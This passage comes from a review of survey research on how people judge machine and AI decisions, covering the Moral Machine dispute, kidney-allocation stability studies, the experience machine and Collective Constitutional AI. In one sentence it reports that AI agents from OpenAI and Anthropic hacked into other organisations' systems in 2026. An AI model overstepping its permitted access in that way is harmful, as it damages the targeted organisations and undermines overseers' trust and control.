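Nguyen and colleagues then taught most participants a rule under which a small change in fault could eliminate the victim's compensation or make one defendant liable for all of it. Few participants changed their answers much. Those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption, without mentioning the rule. This also suggests that verdicts can shape beliefs about the facts.

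### Whether familiarity has changed the assumptions

Several of these studies predate widespread chatbot use. By June 2026, almost half of US adults had used a chatbot, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Familiarity could narrow the range of assumptions if everyone now pictures the same few products. It could also widen the range, because "AI" may now bring to mind a chatbot, a driverless car or an agent that works unsupervised for hours, and about half of adults still have no experience with chatbots to draw on.

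No one seems to have asked similar groups, before and after chatbots became common, what they pictured. Chen and Xie come closest, because they adapted their mine train scenario from a 2015 experiment. They found no significant difference between the robot and the repairman. They report that a 2025 paper by Malle and others, covering 13 studies, also found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas, but blame humans less for failing to act.

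People still judge humans and machines differently in other kinds of case. Chen and Xie report that when Kneer and Viehoff (2025) asked about sharing out scarce resources, people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. Earlier work also found that the type of dilemma affects these judgments. In train dilemmas like Chen and Xie's, Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person to save four, but blamed humans more for the sacrifice. In the drone story, by contrast, people blamed the human more than the machines for calling off the strike. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* also describes the evidence on blame as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

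These comparisons concern average verdicts, which don't show how much people's pictures of the machine varied.

The shares of respondents who denied that the machine was a moral agent aren't comparable between Chen and Xie's survey and the older data from Malle and colleagues, because the questions and the methods of counting objections differed. In Chen and Xie's survey, 7.6% of those who read about the robot without its engineers objected that robots lack moral agency, and 12.4% did so when the text mentioned the engineers. In the older data, 29% rejected the AI as a moral agent and 51% rejected the drone. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort brief explanations by theme, whereas Malle and colleagues searched for any phrase that denied the machine moral agency. Someone can also say that a robot should divert a train without thinking of it as a moral agent, but it is harder to say how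 much blame the robot deserves without thinking of it that way.

Chen and Xie also found no sign that people who knew more about AI, used it more often or had training in it judged the mine train scenario differently. This is some evidence against a large effect of familiarity. But the analysis was exploratory, and frequent chatbot users may know no more than anyone else about repair robots.

News may matter as much as personal use. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge AIs in general by the actions of one. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems. Someone who has read about this may assume that a bank's AI assistant is likely to exceed its instructions. Few of Chen and Xie's participants would have had reason to assume this in August 2025.

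Researchers could track such changes by asking people what they think the machine is. Langer and colleagues asked participants to explain in their own words what an "algorithm" or an "artificial intelligence" is, but left the answers out of the paper and offered them on request.

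## The Moral Machine and the dispute over its answers

The largest public survey about how an AI should behave concerns a self-driving car that is about to kill someone. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two drawings of a car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car stays on course in one drawing and swerves in the other, and skulls mark those who would die. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings. This is a *forced choice*, because the page has no button for rejecting both.

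In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million of these decisions, made in ten languages by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. A full session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six features, with two dilemmas each for age, gender, fitness, social status, the number of lives, and whether the victims are people or pets. The last dilemma mixes characters at random. The website also varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether the car's passengers are at risk, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so two visitors will hardly ever see the same set.

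### From clicks to weights

Suppose a visitor saves two girls who are crossing legally and lets two elderly women in the car die. The click doesn't show whether the visitor cared about age, the law or the fact that the women were passengers. *Conjoint analysis* separates these by comparing a great many clicks. Because the website combines the features at random, or in proportions that the researchers can correct for, younger and older characters appear in similar situations on average. If visitors save the younger ones more often, age must be the reason. The weight for age is the difference between two shares:

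> weight for age = P(saved | younger) − P(saved | older)

P(saved | younger) is the share of dilemmas about age in which visitors save the younger group, averaged over all the other features. The weight is the difference between this share and the same share for the older group, and it was 0.49. Visitors must save exactly one of the two groups in each dilemma, so a weight of 0.49 means that they saved the younger group about 75% of the time, not that 49% of visitors wanted to save the young.

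The other weights were 0.58 for saving people rather than pets, 0.51 for saving more lives, and 0.35 each for saving people who cross legally and people of higher status. The weights for saving the fit (0.16), women (0.12) and pedestrians rather than passengers (0.10) were smaller, and the weight for staying on course was 0.06.

A weight is an average, so populations with very different views can produce the same one. If everybody cared moderately about age, visitors might save the younger group 75% of the time. The figure would also be 75% if half of them always saved the younger group and the other half ignored age, saving the younger group 50% of the time. In the second case, half of the visitors would want cars to ignore age, but nobody could tell that from the weight.

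This dispute matters to regulators. A German ethics commission proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that any government adopting this rule must prepare for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. Their warning assumes that respondents' answers reflect what people want from real cars.

### What the drawings leave open

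The drawings do not show how fast the car is going. Someone who pictures a slow car may doubt that anyone would die, while someone who pictures a fast one may wonder why it was speeding towards a crossing and blame its manufacturer. Nothing shows who was responsible for the brakes, although some dilemmas include a traffic light that shows whether the pedestrians are breaking the law.

The skulls are meant to leave no doubt about who dies. Visitors can also click a button to read a description. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces one in which swerving into a concrete barrier "will result in the death of the passengers". But readers of Shou and colleagues' trolley dilemmas often doubted outcomes that the text said "will" happen. Visitors to the Moral Machine may likewise assume that airbags give the passengers a better chance of surviving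 than the pedestrians have, which would be a reason to swerve even if they value both groups equally.

The scenarios also assume that the car can identify the people it might hit. The characters include doctors, executives, criminals and homeless people, and visitors may differ in whether they picture a car that can tell them apart. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they treated both the deaths and the identification of the characters as 100% certain, which they call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues add that respondents must accept that the car is driving at an unsafe speed near a crossing, that it has no other way to stop, and that the pedestrians stay where they are, as if paralysed.

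In the supplement to their 2018 article, the researchers checked whether visitors recognised the characters by comparing decisions made with and without opening the description. The weights had the same direction in both groups and were larger among those who had read it, so unclear drawings probably did not inflate the results. This evidence is useful, but visitors chose whether to read the description, and those who did may have been more careful in general. The description also names the characters and their fates without explaining how a car would recognise an executive, so the check does not cover that.

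### An option to treat lives equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that a person who thinks cars should ignore age cannot say so when the only choice is between killing a child and killing an old man. To test whether this mattered, they asked 2,352 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom eight questions about how self-driving cars should be programmed, with each question about a single feature. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had to say which of two groups the car should kill to save the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

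When people had only two options, their answers closely resembled the Moral Machine's. About 96% wanted to save children rather than elderly people, and 88% wanted to save women rather than men. When people could choose equal treatment, 77% did so for age and 98% for gender. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of lives.

Participants were randomly assigned to see the third option, so the option itself must have caused the difference. If forced to choose, nearly everyone who wanted men and women treated equally would presumably have picked one or the other, and most would have picked women. That choice may reflect a slight preference or only the requirement to answer, and it does not show that people want the preference built into a car.

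In a reply published alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the two original options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested an equally accurate wording for the third, that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which few people would find as appealing.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering people's personal features. Support for ignoring age was 61%, compared with 77% for equal treatment in the first study. Awad and colleagues note that support for the third option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Differences between the samples may explain some of the drop, because the first study also included British participants and recruited people of different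 ages more evenly. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (93%), fitness (89%) and status (85%), but 53% now wanted to save people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

A third study asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would use only facts about the situation, such as how many people would die. The other would also use people's age, gender and status. About 90% chose the first car. But the question grouped age, gender and status together, so somebody who wanted to save children but was appalled by ranking people by status would also have had to choose the first car.

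### What the sliders showed

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After finishing their 13 dilemmas, visitors could go to a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor could ask for equal treatment by leaving it in the middle. On this page, 585,531 visitors moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw it.

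Most of their settings agreed with the original results. The sliders for people over pets, more lives, younger lives and legal crossing leaned clearly to one side. Those for fitness, gender, passengers and staying on course were most often in the middle, consistent with their small weights. Only the social status setting clearly contradicted the original results. Visitors had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas, but the most common choice on the slider was to treat everyone equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas had picked up a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

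Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024), Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that visitors had moved. This rules out simple inattention but not reluctance, since someone who moves a slider halfway to the middle is still influenced by where it began.

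The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that people mostly want cars to ignore gender and fitness, and that many more want them to save as many lives as possible. The slider results on status support Bigman and Gray. The two sides disagree mainly about age.

Age could have a large weight in the Moral Machine results even if most visitors wanted cars to ignore it. Awad and colleagues argue that these visitors could have ignored age themselves, for example by always keeping the car on course, and that if millions had done this, age would have come last of the nine features. But age would come last only if nearly everyone ignored it. If 61% of visitors ignored age and 39% always saved the younger group, in line with Bigman and Gray's second study, the weight for age would be 0.39, and age would still rank third.

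The same calculation does not work for status. If 85% of visitors had ignored status, its weight could have been at most 0.15, but it was 0.35. Unless visitors held very different views from Bigman and Gray's participants, many who wanted status ignored must have saved executives anyway.

### What "equally" tells the car to do

Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Treating them equally could mean that the car ignores their gender and stays on course, which kills the woman. It could also mean that the car picks one at random, or that self-driving cars alternate, killing a man in one such accident and a woman in the next. A respondent who chooses "equally" may have any of these in mind.

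Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that these rules share *impartiality*, meaning that personal characteristics do not influence the decision. Impartiality excludes some reasons for choosing a victim but does not determine what the car should do, so it needs a second rule. The choice of that rule can affect how many people die. In one of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves, and it can swerve to save either one but not both. A car that always stays on course would kill both.

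To see which rules people prefer, they gave 102 participants three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Every participant answered each dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

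The dilemma mattered more than the rule. The table shows the share of answers that favoured ignoring each feature, next to the feature's weight in the Moral Machine.

| Feature | Moral Machine weight | Bigman and Gray's second study | Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.12 | 93% | 90% |
| Status | 0.35 | 85% | 74% |
| Age | 0.49 | 61% | 41% |

All three methods ranked the features in the same order, even though "status" meant an executive or a homeless person in one study and a doctor or a homeless person in another. But the share of people who wanted cars to ignore age fell from 61% to 41%. Chance alone can shift the result of a study of 102 people by about ten points either way, which is too little to explain the fall. Paulo and colleagues think it probably happened because their participants had to accept a specific rule, whereas Bigman and Gray left the meaning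 of equality open. A vague option can attract people who would reject every precise version of it, as well as people who each prefer a different version.

The differences between the three rules are harder to interpret. Participants may have preferred staying on course because they dislike making a car kill someone deliberately, rather than because they see it as the best form of impartiality. They also saw all three rules, with instructions to pay attention to the differences, which probably encouraged them to give different answers. The study also could not show what Bigman and Gray's participants had understood by "equally" four years earlier.

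### Misreadings, wording and missing answers

The clearest result of the exchange is that adding a third option changed people's answers. This doesn't show that people misunderstood the Moral Machine, as is sometimes claimed, because people who picture exactly the same crash can still answer differently when a better option is available. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), which put the dilemmas to chatbots, similarly draws on earlier research to suggest that dilemmas without a neutral option may exaggerate some preferences, since many people choose one when they can.

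The effect of leaving out the word "kill" is harder to interpret. Some participants may have understood that somebody would die under either option and still preferred the one that sounded kinder. That would be a *framing effect*, in which the wording changes how attractive an option seems but not what people think will happen. Others may have thought that nobody would die if the car treated everyone equally, a possibility that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair raise. They would have construed the scenario differently and had a good reason for their answer. Either explanation would account for the fall in support when the new wording mentioned killing. Asking participants how many people would die under each option could have helped distinguish these two explanations.

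The answers to the question about numbers are the best hint that some people misread the third option. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 40% chose equal treatment over saving more lives. If equal treatment meant a random choice, the car would kill the larger group about half the time. Hardly anyone seems to want that, since only 0.3% chose to save fewer people. Some of the 40% may have meant that every life counts the same, which is a common argument for saving more people. When Bigman and Gray reworded the option in their second study, support for it fell to 18%.

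Bigman and Gray also asked about a policy for all cars, whereas the Moral Machine showed a drawing of one crash. Chen and Xie found that people judged a robot's choice differently when the text mentioned that engineers had programmed it. But mentioning programming can't be the main explanation for the different results here, because Bigman and Gray's two-option questions were also about programming and gave much the same results as the drawings.

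The drawings don't specify the car's speed, the chance of survival or how reliably the car could tell a child from an adult. The studies varied the answers and the wording, but not these details. How much these omissions influenced the original 40 million decisions is still unknown.

### What a larger sample can correct

Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, have a reasonable defence of its simplicity. They argue that a realistic crash would involve so many details that any conclusion would apply only to crashes like it, while a simple dilemma can isolate a general principle. They deliberately left out the option of driving slowly and stopping safely, because it would have removed the difficult choice. They also see the dilemmas as a simplified form of a real problem about risk. When a car passes between a truck and a cyclist, how much room it leaves for each affects who dies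 over millions of journeys. Under one program, 15 passengers and five cyclists might die, and under another, one passenger and 19 cyclists.

They can also cite many checks as evidence that the results did not come from random confusion. The weights barely changed with the order of the dilemmas or the side of the screen each outcome appeared on, and they ranked similarly on phones and computers. Most visitors who gave their details were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. But when the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the census, only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. Bigman and Gray later reproduced the main results with different people and a simpler questionnaire.

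These checks give good reason to think that the same questions would get the same answers again, but less reason to think that people answered the question the researchers meant to ask, because a misreading that most people share would also pass every check.

Suppose 60% of people would save the younger group if they pictured a car that sometimes mistakes adults for children. The drawings lead everyone to picture a car that never makes this mistake, and the share rises to 75%. A researcher who wants to know the first figure makes a typical error that depends on the number of independent answers, *n*:

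> typical error = √(0.15² + 0.75 × 0.25 / *n*)

The first term under the root is the effect of the shared misreading, and the second is random sampling error. The typical error is 15.6 percentage points with 100 answers and 15.0 with a million. The additional answers remove almost all of the random error but don't reduce the error from the misreading. They could even do harm, since the researcher would now report 75% with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. The Moral Machine's standard error for age, 0.0008, is similarly small, but it measures only random sampling error.

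Misreadings that favour neither side can also distort the results of a very large survey. If a fifth of visitors could not tell which characters were older and clicked at random, a true weight of 0.60 would shrink to 0.48. Such shrinkage would fit the finding that the weights were larger among people who had read the descriptions.

Combining several methods helps more than adding respondents, provided that the methods don't share the same errors. The sliders provide weak support because the same visitors answered them on the same website, straight after seeing the drawings. Bigman and Gray's questions provide stronger support because they didn't rely on those drawings or visitors. The preference for saving more lives has held up fairly well across methods, with 82% support in their second study. The preference for saving the young has not been refuted, but its size depends heavily on the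 question.

Agreement between methods also doesn't guarantee accuracy when people in different countries misread a scenario differently. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and Awad and colleagues suggest that these visitors were used to people breaking rules. If so, visitors may have differed by country in how reckless they imagined someone crossing on a red light to be. The difference between the countries' weights would then come partly from what people pictured.

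### From weights to rules

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive. Awad and colleagues have also written that the answers are not enough on their own to decide how cars should be programmed. Other researchers have still used them as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each language model's nine weights are from those of the original visitors. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of voting methods, treats each country's weights as a voter choosing between policies.

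*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies the weights further from their original setting, using countries' scores to audit robots in dilemmas where nobody dies. The scale runs from the country with the weakest preference to the one with the strongest, so Japan's score of 0.00 for saving more people means that its preference was the weakest, not that it had none.

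*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which came out before the main results, made more direct use of the data. It used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to build a system that makes such choices automatically. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) explains how a car could apply the method. The car would describe each possible outcome as a list of features, multiply each feature by the average weight the public gives it, add the results and choose the outcome with the highest score.

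This procedure can turn a minority's preference into a rule for everyone. Suppose 93% of people give gender a weight of zero because they want cars to ignore it, and the other 7% want cars to save women. The average weight is small but positive. Whenever the car must choose between a man and a woman who differ only in gender, the woman's side scores slightly higher, so the car kills the man.

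## Asking the same people again, and asking them why

A Moral Machine visitor who chose to have the car save the woman might have chosen the man a day later. Hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice, so nobody knows how often visitors would have repeated their choices. Researchers can measure this by asking people the same question again. They can also ask people to explain their answers, which may show what each person pictured.

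### The same two patients, ten times

The most detailed evidence comes from a choice that hospitals face when two patients need a kidney and only one is available. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, with each patient described by a few facts. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped at random and the facts reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

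The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. Three of its repeated pairs were uncontroversial, and over 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The other three were controversial, including this one:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
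| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Boerstler and colleagues measured *response stability* as the percentage of showings in which a person chose the patient they picked most often. Someone who picks Patient A in eight showings out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% for the uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

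People's answers in a second survey would differ from their first answers more often than these figures suggest, because either the first or the second answer could be the one that is unusual for that person. For the pair in the table, the published averages imply that two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for two answers from different people, since the sample split 53% to 47%. So roughly two fifths of the variance in the answers came from inconsistency within individuals. If the survey had asked the question only once, all of that variance would have looked like disagreement between people.

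### What a changed answer can mean

Someone who switches from Patient A to Patient B may not have been paying attention, may have come to care less about dependants, or may have pictured the patients differently. For example, they might imagine Patient A's dependant on Monday as a widow with nobody else to look after her, and on Thursday as a grandfather whose other children live next door. Both fit the table, so the person's answer can change even though their values have not.

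Carelessness seems to explain little of the switching. Boerstler and colleagues discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. They also asked people to confirm every choice, and for each repeated pair, people went back and changed their choice in fewer than 2% of showings. People took longer over their unusual answers. For the pair in the table, these averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. A careless person would presumably be quicker, although someone distracted by a text message would also be slow.

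There is better evidence that people switch when the choice is close. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact, then added up the weights to score each patient. In the controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43).

A person whose scores for the two patients are nearly equal may find the choice agonising, or may be indifferent and pick either one. The researchers point out that an indifferent person can have a consistent view and still change their answer. A forced choice hides this indifference. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) notes that earlier research on such decisions concentrated on strict preferences, which don't allow for people who can't decide. A new construal would also have the most effect on close calls, since picturing a slightly needier grandfather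 could change the choice. Boerstler and colleagues did not ask people what they had pictured, so their data can't separate these explanations.

### Drift and noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but the results come from the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

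The study described each patient by eight facts and again repeated six pairs, twice in every session. In two of the pairs, one fact favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two more, two facts favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer between about 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable on the two pairs where the facts split one to seven.

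These figures can't be compared directly with Boerstler and colleagues', because stability looks higher when people see a pair fewer times. Someone who chose by coin toss would score about 59% on average over 20 showings (the most in Boerstler's larger study), but 66% over six, the number a person saw in three of Keswani's sessions.

To find out whether people's values were drifting or their answers were just noisy, Keswani and colleagues looked beyond the repeated pairs. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, and used it to predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs. They then measured how far the models from two sessions agreed:

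> model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. A person with steady values but noisy answers should have similar models in every session, if there are enough answers to average out the noise. The researchers divided people into four groups by splitting them at the median on both measures.

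| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | They did the same, but used more facts to begin with |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | They went on using many facts in much the same way |
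| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | They went on using many facts, but changed how much each one counted |

The 55 people in the third group seem to have steady values but answer inconsistently. The 153 in the last group are harder to interpret. Sixty answers are not many for estimating the weights of eight facts, so a person who answers erratically can produce a different model every session even if their values don't change.

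Boerstler and colleagues tried to allow for this problem by simulating people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. The simulated people's models agreed from session to session 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real participants, and the researchers took the difference as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated people never wavered, so a real person with fixed values who wavers over close calls would also score below 89%.

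The time between sessions gives a better way to tell noise from drift. Noise should make two sessions disagree equally whether they are two or ten days apart, whereas drift should make sessions disagree more the further apart they are. Keswani and colleagues found that models did become less alike as the gap grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Drift therefore probably accounts for little of the instability over this short period. It could matter more over months or years, which the study did not cover.

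Instability also made people's answers harder to predict. The researchers trained models on part of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. One common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it made more mistakes about every group. Predictions for the last group also tended to get worse the further the test questions were from the session used for training.

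When a person's earlier and later answers conflict, it is unclear which an AI system should learn from. People who came to rely on a single fact may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide. Or they may have been tired of reading eight facts about each of 120 patients, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an individual's choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

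### Steady answers that rest on a misreading

Suppose Ben reads the bank vignette ten times and pictures the tenant every time. His answers would be stable, but the bank still couldn't learn from them whether he wants it to protect the retired man.

Conrad and Schober's telephone survey shows how asking a question again can fail to reveal a misunderstanding. About twice as many answers changed in the second interview when interviewers could explain the questions as when they only reread them. The extra changes suggest that some people had misunderstood the questions and would have done so again without an explanation.

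Language models can be extremely consistent when asked the same question again. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented several models with 14 pairs of patients, 60 times each. The models, which are no longer the latest, mostly gave the same answer to a pair every time. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred the patient with fewer dependants when the two were otherwise identical, whereas most people chose the one with more.

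### What people read into a patient's description

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to explain their choices as they made them. The interviewers used two of the controversial pairs from Boerstler's study, including the one in the table above, on which the participants split 12 to 8 in favour of Patient A.

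The interviews gave the number of dependants but not their ages. One participant chose Patient A after imagining the dependant was a child, for whom ten more years with a parent would be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". In Boerstler's study the dependants were elderly, so this reason would not have applied. Two other participants thought child dependants mattered only if they were young, and another said that having dependants doesn't mean somebody will take care of a kidney.

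Participants also interpreted years on the waiting list differently. Some took them as a sign of how urgently the patient needed a kidney, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some as a place in a queue that the hospital ought to respect. A model of their choices could assign the same weight to waiting time for all of them. But if the hospital had a direct medical measure of urgency, those who cared about urgency could ignore waiting time, while those who believed in the queue would object to ignoring it.

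They differed in a similar way over obesity. Some took it as a sign of a riskier operation and others as a sign of irresponsible behaviour, while a few warned that it might result from poverty or a genetic condition. These differences mix construals, beliefs and values, but a bare choice between A and B would not have revealed any of them.

Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgements, and several wanted more information about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may answer inconsistently if they fill in the missing information differently on different occasions. This is the best available link between how people read a scenario and changes in their answers, but it is a conjecture because they interviewed each person only once. The five-session study asked about reasons only at the end of the last session. None of these studies asked people what they had pictured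 each time they changed an answer.

### Reasons for refusing the experience machine

Researchers can also ask a larger group for written reasons and sort them into categories, which takes less work than reading 20 interviews closely. Dan Weijers did this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's famous thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem, while they believed it was real. Many philosophers have argued that if people would refuse to connect to it, there must be more to a good life than how it feels.

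Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused the machine rejected one of the scenario's assumptions. They worried, for example, that the machine would break down or fail to deliver the promised happiness. Another 10% showed what Weijers called overactive imagination, adding features Nozick had not intended. A further 9% disliked having to leave the machine every two years, which was part of Nozick's first version but irrelevant to his question.

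If these categories don't overlap, about 35 of the 66 gave a reason that does not bear on whether reality matters in itself. Eight more gave reasons too vague to classify. That leaves about 23 students who refused the machine for a reason that may be relevant and 13 who accepted it, so refusals make up 64% of the remaining answers, down from 84% of the full set. This comparison is still lopsided because it removes misreadings only from the refusals, and some of the 13 may have accepted a machine that Nozick did not describe.

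The result also depends on who sorts the answers. Weijers counted students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing it, so these students may have understood him. It also reports a later study by Guido Löhr, in which such failures of imagination affected 39% of the laypeople who chose reality and 46% of the philosophers. Evidently, people trained in thought experiments do not always accept the stated facts.

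### When annotators compare their readings

Researchers can also show people one another's interpretations and ask whether they still disagree. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) did this with Reddit comments. Three annotators read each comment in its original conversation and judged whether it might be toxic. If they found a toxic implication, they wrote down the main one and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned and whether it was about that person's behaviour, character or situation. Their answers often differed. On the last question, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.24 across six languages, where 1 is perfect agreement.

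The annotators then reviewed 47 of the English comments again, this time seeing one another's answers. At first, all three had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their own mistakes and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally correct, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question.

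For instance, one comment discussed whether God was punishing Turkey with an earthquake for President Erdoğan's abandonment of secularism. One annotator had recorded that Muslim Turks had come to harm, and the other two that Erdoğan or his government had behaved badly. The comment implied both, so the annotators did not really disagree. They attributed most of the remaining differences to readings that they did not share but considered valid.

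The exercise covered only comments for which the annotators had already given the same answers to the opening questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. It therefore shows that many disputes about what a comment implied were only apparent, but it did not test disputes about whether a comment was toxic. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, and people may be generous towards a colleague's answer when they can see it.

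Verdicts on a vignette would be harder to reconcile, because a comment can imply two things at once, but a bank has to either freeze a transfer or let it through. Even if Anna and Ben talked and found that they agreed about both customers, the bank would still need a way to tell those customers apart.

### Reasons that come after the answer

People may not know why they gave an answer, and may come up with a plausible reason when asked. Weijers acknowledges that a student's choice could have had an unconscious cause. In an earlier round of the surveys, 48% thought that a stranger called Boris should connect to an experience machine, but only 16% of those who read Nozick's scenario chose the machine for themselves. The wording and the students differed, but the gap suggests that people's attachment to their present lives affects the choice. A student influenced by that attachment could sincerely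 write that they refused the machine because reality matters.

The kidney studies show that people's stated reasons can diverge from their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked people who had finished all five sessions to score the importance of each fact, then compared these scores with the weights estimated from their choices. The mismatch was largest in the two groups with the most stable answers, who had based their choices on very few facts but reported that more of them were important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when the researchers compared rankings or written descriptions instead.

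A reason that someone invents afterward can look the same as a real one. Researchers can sometimes test for this, as Shou and colleagues did by adding an option that nobody would need to defend, but the test requires another experiment. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. As they talked, four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about which facts mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. The revised answers may be better, but they no longer show what these people would have said in a survey.

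A stated reason is still useful as a guess that researchers can check. If a participant says they chose Patient A for the sake of a child, the interviewer can say that the dependant is 80 years old and see whether the participant changes their mind.

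## Surveys that AI developers use to set model behaviour

The researchers who interviewed people about kidney patients could ask participants what they had imagined. An AI developer that surveys the public usually has only written answers, which it must turn into something a chatbot can follow. Research on how to do this rarely explains what the answers are meant to measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of work on making AI systems act on human values, found that 79% of the papers it covered neither defined nor described "values", although 90% treated them as measurable.

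### Public votes on general principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), an early project, asked 1,002 US adults for principles instead of verdicts on scenarios. Participants could propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The results were intended for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model chooses between replies by consulting a written list of principles.

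Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant and offensive statements, leaving 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. To score a statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. They had chosen the cut-off to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the list that the AI company Anthropic had written for its own chatbot.

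Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording all left room for their own judgement, which could weaken the claim that the list represents what the public wants. To limit this, several people did the merging independently and settled their differences by consensus.

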